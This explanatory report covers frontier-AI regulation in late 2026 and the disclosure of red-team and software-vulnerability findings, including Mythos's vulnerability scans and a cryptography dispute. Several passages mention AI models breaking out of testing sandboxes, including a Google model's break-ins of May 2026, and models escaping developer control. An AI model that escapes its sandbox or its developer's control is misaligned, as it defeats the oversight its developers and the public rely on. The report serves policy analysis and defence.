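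The Act gives the European Commission stronger enforcement powers than any American state has. From August 2026, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers don't need the Commission's approval before they release a model.

### Voluntary access in Washington

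At the federal level, President Donald Trump has chosen voluntary arrangements. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes his order of 2 June 2026, which added to CAISI's existing testing agreements with developers. The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before a wider release. The next step would be a limited release to trusted partners.

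A developer can decline to grant access, or it can grant access, receive an alarming result and release the model anyway. The order expressly rules out reading it as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Levi and colleagues point out that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or trusted-partner status. That gives companies an incentive to take part, but not to hold back a model after a bad result.

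In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that the accord left regulation possible but mostly covered voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

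### The FRONTIER Act

Several members of Congress want more than that. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to committee on 23 July. By mid-November the bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

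The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate and report at least every six months. It would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't ask for changes first.

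"Adequate" here means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a more useful model is allowed to carry more risk. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small chance of an engineered epidemic, and much of the evidence about benefits would come from the company that wants to sell the model.

Under the bill, a bad report wouldn't stop a release by itself. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to judge whether that response was adequate. Developers could be fined for refusing access or failing to reply. The bill doesn't set a fine for failing to fix a weakness, although the department could write rules that require repairs.

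If the verifier found an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use:

1. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too urgent.
2. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
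3. A final order, with written reasons, would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it after making new findings.
4. The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Before that, it could go to court only on constitutional grounds.

A model could therefore be off the market for 45 days before a judge considered whether the evidence justified it. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

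The Secretary could also tie an order to particular safeguards, for example by forbidding release until a certain filter was in place. This would be a conditional commitment imposed from outside. But the bill doesn't firmly connect these orders to tests. The Secretary "may" act on a very bad red-team result but never has to. The Secretary could also issue an order without any test, because a technical assessment is required only if the department has already published methods for one, and a provisional order doesn't require an assessment at all.

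The bill's effect would also depend on how courts read "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Under a literal reading, the risk has to be present or impending but the disaster doesn't, so a model that could help a novice make a weapon might qualify on the day of its release. A court that gave "imminent" its everyday meaning might want evidence that somebody was about to attack, which red-teamers could almost never provide.

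The reporting rules are much broader. A developer would have to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, takes this to include any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox, and complains that the government could learn of many incidents but act only on large ones. Under that reading, Google would have had to report its model's break-ins of May 2026 within days instead of disclosing them in September. The Secretary could not have suspended the model without finding a much larger danger.

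### Anthropic's draft and the Senate talks

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early, private draft bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. Developers would have to test their models for serious risks, and registered outside evaluators would review them regularly. The Commerce Department would need an order from a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model. It could seek one if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

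The draft is narrower than what Amodei proposed in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* also listed automated AI research that could speed up the other three dangers, and it would have let the government block a model that presented "unacceptable risks". Under the draft, the ability to automate AI research would not be grounds for halting a model unless the model also posed one of the listed dangers. Anthropic's own policy treats that ability as the main reason the company might still have to delay a model.

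Senate negotiators have discussed a similar power. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and the government could block certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. The senators disagreed about who should run the tests. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September. Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Opponents also blocked a separate bill that would have given the government 45 days of access.

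As of 4 December, Congress had not agreed on the main elements of a bill, according to the Associated Press. Democrats will control both chambers next year, but Trump could still veto what they pass. Members also disagree about whether federal law should override state law. The FRONTIER Act would override much of what California, New York and Illinois require. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further than any of these bills. They have proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place, regardless of test results.

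| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it requires of developers | Who could stop a model | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish and follow a framework | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; file a disclosure statement | Nobody, on safety grounds | $1 million, then $3 million |
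| Illinois act | Takes effect January 2027 | Safety and reporting duties; annual compliance audit from 2028 | Nobody | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | In force | Test models adversarially; mitigate systemic risk | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Executive order of June 2026 | In effect | Nothing; access is voluntary | Nobody | None |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committee | Publish and follow a framework; outside audits and assessments | Secretary of Commerce | $10 million a day; prison if wilful |
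| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Test models; publish safety plans; outside review | Federal judge | Not public |

An example with invented numbers shows why the fourth column matters more than the fifth. Suppose a developer's only model earns $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year, and needs another 90 days of work on its safeguards. Waiting would cost $1.8 billion in lost revenue. Releasing the model immediately would risk a fine of $1 million in California, about $219 million in Europe, or $900 million for defying a FRONTIER Act order throughout the 90 days. A company that cared only about money would pay any of these fines rather than wait. It would find it much harder to ignore a recall, an injunction or the prospect of prison.

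### Aircraft, drugs and the burden of proof

Amodei would model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with compulsory outside testing and a power to block or reverse a release. He defends the power to block mainly by comparing AI with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly.

The comparison with aircraft supports compulsory testing quite well, because people who might die in an epidemic can't inspect a model, just as passengers can't inspect an aircraft's design. But an airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it. Anthropic's draft would give the government something closer to a power of recall, since a developer could release a model unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it.

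The difference matters most when test results are inconclusive, as they were for Claude Opus 4. An approval system would block such a model until its developer showed it was safe enough, while a court-order system would allow its release because the government couldn't show it was dangerous. Since tests of frontier models are often inconclusive, who bears the burden of proof could affect more releases than the exact threshold.

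Certification would also be harder for AI than for aircraft. Engineers can test a wing by bending it until it breaks, but nobody can test a model by having novices make and release a real pathogen. A certified aircraft design stays much the same for years, while developers update their models every few months and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks. A regulator would have to decide which updates needed a new certificate.

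### Speed and expertise

Drug approval shows how slow such a system can get. Amodei says drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he wants regulators to speed it up because he expects AI to produce many more candidates. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so even a 30-day review would have taken up a third to a half of the time between the two releases.

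This is a strong objection to requiring approval for every model, but a much weaker one to an emergency power, which delays only the models the government acts against. The 72-hour deadline for verifiers is short compared with the 27 days OpenAI spent on Astra between its first doubts and the release.

A harder problem is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, as Amodei grants. Drawing on Anthropic's experience, he writes that a company with a fixed list of safety requirements may well spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little, while missing some of the biggest risks. Anthropic could rewrite its list, but Congress would find it much harder to rewrite a law. A vague standard avoids this problem but is open to Hochul's objection that companies can't tell what it requires.

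The FRONTIER Act would leave the details to regulations that the Commerce Department reviews every year, and most of the technical work to licensed verifiers. That seems better than writing tests into a statute. But this approach depends on the department hiring people who can tell a good verifier from a bad one, and AI companies will compete for the same people.

### Favouritism and capture

A Commerce Secretary with the power to block models could suspend one company's model and overlook the same fault in a competitor's. Amodei wants protections against political favouritism, and having to convince a judge before blocking a model is a fairly strong one. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary more freedom at the start, but would require them to notify Congress within three days of any order and publish final orders with redactions. The Secretary's emergency power would also be the only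 lawful way for anyone in the executive branch, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

Regulated companies could also capture the people who check them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier would have reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate repair. But the developer would choose the verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. The Boeing 737 MAX is a cautionary example. The FAA had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees, and 346 people died in two crashes before regulators grounded it.

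Some also suspect that large companies want strict rules because small competitors can't afford to follow them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's proposed rules would exempt developers that earn less than $500 million a year from AI and spend less than $1 billion a year on AI research. This exemption answers the objection for start-ups, but a company that had just crossed either threshold would feel the costs more than Anthropic would.

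### Open weights and foreign developers

The size of a training run is a convenient legal trigger because a developer knows it in advance, but it becomes a worse measure of danger as methods improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of a normal year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, so a developer could eventually build a dangerous model that the emergency power didn't cover.

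Foreign developers are hard to punish even when the law covers them. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies operating in American interstate or foreign commerce, which might include a Chinese developer that sells access to Americans. But it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, or to imprison its managers. The public also gains less from blocking an American model when a Chinese model of similar ability remains available. Blocking one would still have helped in July 2026, because the British and American institutes found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the strongest American models at hacking.

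The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions of a model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But no order can delete copies that people have already downloaded, so a government that wants to keep open weights from spreading has to act before they are published. Moonshot's planned eleven-day delay in publishing Kimi K3's weights would have given a government with authority over the company time to do so. A developer that published the weights on the first day would leave no such time, and the FRONTIER Act would let it publish its risk assessment alongside them.

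## Sharing vulnerability findings without helping attackers

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of the risk assessments for each new model. More detail makes it easier for outsiders to check whether a developer should have released the model. But a red-team report detailed enough for a researcher to repeat the test may also help a criminal repeat the attack. How much a developer can safely publish depends on what the red team found, and especially on whether anyone can fix it.

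### Three kinds of finding

A red team may find a way past a model's safeguards or evidence of a dangerous capability. The model may also discover a flaw in somebody else's software during a test.

A jailbreak is a flaw in the developer's own product, so the developer can fix it without anyone's help if the model runs on the developer's servers. Anthropic, for example, can do so within days. The fix is rarely complete, because attackers look for variations of the jailbreak. It also doesn't reach copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

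A dangerous capability, such as being able to coach a novice through making a pathogen, isn't a bug that the developer can patch. The developer can only add safeguards, restrict access or withhold the model. Others can also prepare. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers more carefully, and governments can stockpile vaccines. Those defences may take years, but they will still be useful when a less careful developer builds a similar model.

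The AI developer usually can't repair a flaw in outside software. It has to tell the software's maintainers, who write a patch that users then have to install. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method is even harder to fix, because everyone who uses the method has to replace it.

| Finding | Who can act | How fast | Does a fix exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of a hosted model | The developer | Hours to days | Usually, until attackers find a variation |
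| Jailbreak of an open-weight model | Nobody, for copies already downloaded | Never | No |
| Dangerous capability | The developer, by restricting the model; others, by strengthening defences | Days to months for restrictions, often years for defences | No, only protection |
| Flaw in outside software | Its maintainers, then its users | Often weeks for a patch, longer for everyone to install it | Usually |
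| Weakness in an encryption method | Everyone who uses the method | Years | A replacement, which doesn't protect data already stolen |

A single test can produce both evidence of a capability and details of new vulnerabilities. When OpenAI tested Astra on known Chrome flaws, for example, the model also found two that nobody had reported. OpenAI could safely publish Astra's score as evidence of its capability, but publishing details of the two new flaws before a patch was ready would have helped attackers target Chrome users.

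### Secrecy, publication and coordinated disclosure

Software security specialists have argued for decades about whether to publish flaws. To see what the disagreement depends on, suppose that attackers who know of a flaw do harm H each month until someone fixes it.

If the finder keeps the flaw secret, it survives for six months, until the maintainers happen to remove it in a routine update. There is a 10 per cent chance that attackers know about it throughout, so the expected harm is 0.1 × 6 × H, or 0.6H, where H is the harm per month while attackers know about the flaw. If the finder publishes it, every attacker knows, but the maintainers rush to fix it in one month, so the harm is 1.0H, and secrecy causes less expected harm.

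If there is a 30 per cent chance that attackers already know about the vulnerability, the expected harm from secrecy is 1.8H and publication is better. The two policies have the same expected harm when the chance is one in six.

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw first, and the public after a fix or a deadline. Say that the maintainers need 1.5 months because they are under less pressure than they would be after publication:

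| Policy | Months until the fix | Harm if the chance that attackers know is 10% | Harm if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it secret | 6 | 0.6H | 1.8H |
| Publish at once | 1 | 1.0H | 1.0H |
| Tell only those who can fix it | 1.5 | 0.15H | 0.45H |

Coordinated disclosure is better than immediate publication unless the chance that attackers know about the vulnerability is above two thirds. But it is no better than secrecy, with an expected harm of 0.6H, if a leaked report raises that chance from 10 to 40 per cent, or if the maintainers ignore the report and take six months anyway. A deadline discourages maintainers from ignoring the report, because they know that the finder will eventually publish. Finders usually wait 90 days or until a patch is available, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026).

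In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. One of the types he distinguished is the data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly pathogen, where the details themselves are dangerous. An idea hazard requires only a general idea, as when a government learns that a new kind of weapon is possible. Drawing attention to one idea among many that are already public can also help an attacker choose. A developer that removes every technical detail from a report therefore deals with the data hazard but may still give attackers a useful hint.

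In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked whether AI researchers should adopt the openness of software security. They argued that publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, but that nobody should assume the same of AI research. Which side benefits depends on whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway, whether attackers or defenders can make better use of it, and whether an effective fix exists and can spread. A software company can often remove a flaw completely and send the patch to millions of computers, but there is no comparable fix for people's vulnerability to a model that is good at deceiving them.

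### Flaws that don't fit the example

The numbers above apply only if a fix arrives. If none ever does, a developer may do better to publish a general warning and withhold the attack method. Publishing the method would cause harm H every month, or 24H over two years, compared with an expected 2.4H if it stays secret and attackers have a 10 per cent chance of knowing it. The warning matters because people who don't know about a danger can't avoid the product or prepare their own defences.

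On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. It listed its precautions but gave no test scores or descriptions of attacks. OpenAI said it wanted to be open with the public and security specialists about a possible shift in what models could do. The warning gave companies that run important software a reason to secure it quickly. Foreign intelligence services presumably also learned from it that Astra was worth stealing, so it made sense for OpenAI to strengthen protection of the model's weights at the same time.

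Many models may also share a flaw. A jailbreak written for one chatbot sometimes works on its competitors, so the finder may have to decide whether to tell ten companies instead of one. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking the report, the chance that at least one leaks is about 40 per cent. In the example, that is enough to cancel the advantage over secrecy. The companies will also fix the flaw at different speeds. If nine finish within a week and the tenth takes six months, publishing after a week exposes the tenth company's customers, while waiting longer keeps independent researchers from checking the nine repairs.

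Attackers also become more likely to know about a flaw over time. If Mythos can find a flaw today, someone else with a comparable model can find it later, so a flaw that seemed safely secret in April may be known to attackers by December. Flaws that AI models discover are therefore more urgent to fix than flaws that took a human expert years to find.

Finally, attackers can still exploit a flaw after it is patched. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what changed, then attack people who haven't updated. Waiting a while after a patch to publish the details gives users time to install it. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices, and built an attack that could let someone run a convincing fake website for a bank. Help Net Security reported in May that the maintainers had patched the flaw but the technical details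 were still secret.

### What secrecy costs a conditional commitment

A developer that withholds its findings makes its promises harder to check. Suppose a company has promised to add stronger safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 60 per cent on a test of weapons knowledge. It announces that its new model passed and keeps everything else confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether the model scored 30 per cent, or scored 58 per cent after the company replaced some questions, allowed only one attempt at each and left the model's refusals switched on.

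Much of what outsiders need to know would not help an attacker much. The company could publish the threshold, the date it set the threshold, the score, the number of attempts and how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, while keeping the questions and the model's answers private. Publishing a score is riskier if it shows which of several dangerous subjects the model is best at, since that could direct an attacker to the subject where the model would help most.

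Belfield suggests that companies disclose which internal and external groups will red-team a model, what resources they have and how many weeks they get. Readers could then compare the plan with what happened. For security measures, he suggests that a company tell the public whether its protection is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its government which of RAND's five security levels it has reached and how.

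The Seoul commitments of 2024 allow this division. Companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should still give the details to trusted actors such as their home governments. However, each company decides for itself what is disproportionate, and has an obvious interest in withholding more.

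Redaction lets a company publish most of a document while removing the dangerous parts. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic lists four main reasons for redacting a Risk Report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. It promises to disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason, although it warns that many reasons will be very general. In a full external review, the reviewer also judges whether the stated reasons are sound, whether Anthropic has reasonably balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the redacted material is relevant to any disagreement about risk.

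Labelling the reasons for removing information is useful because some deserve more trust than others. Removing the wording of a jailbreak protects the public, but removing a training method also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors.

A developer could also prove that it hadn't changed a secret test after seeing the results. Before testing, it would publish a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from the full text of the questions and the pass mark. A reviewer who later received the text could recalculate the hash, and if even one word had changed, the two hashes would almost certainly not match. Matching hashes would show that the developer had kept to its original test, but not whether the test was any good.

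### Bounties, legal protection and shared reports

A developer can't fix a jailbreak it never hears about. Bug bounties, such as Anthropic's for universal jailbreaks, give outsiders a reason to report one instead of selling it. But a bounty covers only the problems the developer has asked for, so a researcher who finds a different one, such as a model revealing private information, may have nowhere to report it.

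Researchers also face legal risks. Terms of service often forbid users from bypassing a model's safeguards, which is what red-teamers do. A company could close a researcher's account or sue, so the researcher may decide it is safer not to report the findings.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes borrowing several practices from software security. Researchers would follow agreed rules of engagement and submit standard reports that let a company reproduce a flaw and judge its severity. Developers would run disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it affected, including other developers whose models might have the same flaw.

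A central place to report flaws would help most with jailbreaks that work on many models, where a lone researcher might not know whom to tell. But it would also hold many unfixed flaws, which would make it an attractive target for attackers. A company's safe harbour also can't bind a prosecutor or another company, so a researcher who tested one jailbreak on chatbots from five companies would need safe harbour from each of them.

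Developers can also test each other's models. In 2025, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 while Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable to simulated misuse. A rival has the skill to find real problems and little reason to downplay them, but it also learns where its competitor is weak. Private exchanges between competitors can also raise antitrust concerns. Belfield suggests sharing only what is necessary, or passing the information through a third party or a government.

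Governments already pass some findings to developers. The American and British testing institutes told Anthropic about the universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards. Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins, report that President Trump's order of June 2026 also provides for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. If it works well, someone who finds a flaw could report it once to the clearinghouse instead of separately to dozens of companies. But governments attack computers as well as defend them. An intelligence agency that learns of an unfixed flaw may prefer to use it for spying, and the company that reported it might never know.

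Each additional recipient also gives attackers another place to steal the finding from. When OpenAI announced its precautions for Astra, it said it would give outside testers recommended security controls for their riskier work.

The customary 90-day deadline doesn't suit all AI findings. A developer can block some jailbreaks in two days, while some encryption methods will take years to replace, and a dangerous capability has no patch to wait for. A more sensible deadline would be the time defenders need to prepare, but that is harder to determine than whether a patch exists.

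### The flaws found by Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders time to fix flaws in their software. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By late May the scans had found 23,019 possible flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity.

Anthropic and six outside security firms then checked 1,752 of the high and critical findings to see how many were real. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that 90.6 per cent were genuine flaws and 62.4 per cent were as serious as the model had estimated. If the 62.4 per cent rate held for all 6,202 high and critical findings, Mythos had found close to 3,900 serious flaws in open-source software.

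For each confirmed flaw, Anthropic or a security firm checked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report for the project's maintainers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch them*, Anthropic had reported 1,596 findings of all severities, including 1,129 sent without extra review at the maintainers' request. Other maintainers, already overwhelmed by poor AI-generated reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

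Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws by that point, and maintainers had fixed 75, or about 14 per cent. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That figure probably understates the delay, because unpatched flaws couldn't yet add their full delay to the average.

Companies that controlled their own software did better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox. In its May update, Anthropic noted that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had more than five times as many patches as usual. These companies pay engineers to fix bugs, whereas many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Anthropic started working with Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project, to help maintainers sort and process the reports.

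The gap had widened by November. On its disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reported that as of 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629. It had therefore sent about 3,500 new reports since May, while the number of known fixes had risen by no more than about 550. At that pace, maintainers would need about three and a half years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog may be smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports will turn out to be mistaken.

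An outside count by VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, was less favourable. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reported 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger as of 9 November. Only 7,349 had public details, and Anthropic had marked just 217 as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

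The two counts apparently cover different sets of findings, since VulnCheck has more public entries than Anthropic has disclosures. The gap between 217 and 629 fixes may have a similar explanation. On either count, maintainers have fixed only a small share.

VulnCheck also questions the quality of the reports. Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Each mistaken report takes time a maintainer could have spent on a real flaw. A finder that checks its reports carefully may therefore get more flaws fixed than one that sends everything it finds.

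In the invented example, telling the maintainers reduced the time to a fix from six months to six weeks, but that assumed they had time to act. If a volunteer receives 100 reports and can fix five flaws a month, fixing them all will take 20 months, and publishing all the details after 90 days would reveal 85 unfixed flaws to attackers. A strict deadline makes sense for a large company that has been ignoring a report, but it is much harder to defend for a small project that is fixing flaws as quickly as it can.

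There is little sign so far that attackers have benefited. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and knew of attacks exploiting only two of them. Attacks often go unnoticed, so the real number may be higher.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) objected to how little the public could check. He welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He thought there was "something fishy about the data" and called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. The company had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but that reason didn't apply to totals, error rates or flaws that maintainers had already fixed. Anthropic now publishes running totals on its dashboard, along with details of each flaw once its disclosure period has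 ended. VulnCheck could criticise Anthropic's figures in November because the company had published them.

### The cryptography dispute of December 2026

Anthropic's first cryptographic discoveries with Mythos were easy to publish because they affected no system in use. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and a new attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Publishing them put almost nobody at risk and let other cryptographers learn from the work.

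The next set caused much more trouble, although it was no more dangerous to existing systems. Anthropic had found a new way to attack some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, the methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. In November it privately showed the results to several cryptographers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes how rumours of a devastating breakthrough spread before Anthropic had published anything.

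Charles Hoskinson, who said Anthropic had briefed him, posted a hash of the paper's title on 29 November. A hash should hide the text it comes from, but Hoskinson hadn't added any random characters to the title before hashing it, so people could hash likely titles until one matched. Somebody had found the title by the next morning, according to the timeline in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*.

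Anthropic published the papers that evening. The new method was faster than existing attacks only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and was far slower for real keys. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, made up of respected cryptographers, released an assessment the same day and found no practical break. Preparing an expert assessment in advance was a good idea, but the episode also shows how soon part of a confidential finding can leak, and that a partial leak can be more alarming than the full result.

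Two days later, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed other discoveries, which affected some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for a faster move to post-quantum methods. They gave no technical details.

On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had gone further in private. Some weeks earlier, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it, according to the summary in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). At the time of the report, neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed or denied the request.

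In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI wrote that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened the security of their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

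The companies did not mention a request to pause. They defended their testing as a way to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time. They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, who had published an article the day before.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, particularly when people need time to protect systems already in use. But Goldwasser distinguishes caution about publishing a discovery from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. She also argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a handful of companies. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company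 that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

The strongest argument for the reported pause is that defenders already know enough about these particular weaknesses. A replacement for the encryption already exists, and the advice to adopt it would be the same however good the attack became. Further research would mainly give attackers something useful to steal. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work, and that the companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

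That case doesn't extend to the post-quantum methods replacing them. Everyone is about to depend on these, so it would be much better to find a weakness now than after the switch. The request as reported covered cryptography research in general, and a small team working with the NSA would probably test the new methods less thoroughly than the companies could on their own. A pause limited to attacks on the old methods would be easier to justify.

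The public warning seems to have worked even without details. WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, an Associated Press story, reports that the internet company Cloudflare moved its deadline for the change from 2029 to 2027 because of "new information". Anthropic and OpenAI moved theirs from several years away to the first half of 2027. If a warning cuts the time to replacement from three years to one, it reduces the expected harm to future messages unless it more than triples the chance that attackers find the weakness.

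Replacing encryption faster doesn't protect messages that spies have already copied. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* describes how intelligence agencies collect encrypted data that they can't yet read, in the hope of reading it later. A company that replaces its encryption in 2027 can't re-encrypt a copy that a foreign government took in 2024. Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can safely publish the details once nearly everyone has installed the patch. But a method for breaking encryption might have to stay secret until the stolen data no longer matters, which could take decades for medical records or the names of spies.

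Such long secrecy would make the companies' conduct very hard to check. They say they reported the weaknesses promptly, but without dates outsiders can't tell whether that means two days or two months. They also did not say in their joint statement whether the discoveries had crossed a threshold in either company's safety framework, though they could probably have done so without helping an attacker.

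VandeHei reports that decisions about releasing models are also kept secret. He says the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". If this is right, some American releases already depend on government test results, even though the order of June 2026 describes a voluntary process. VandeHei approves of the approach, and officials may well have stopped something dangerous. But he names neither the models nor the tests they failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the government held competing companies to the same standard.
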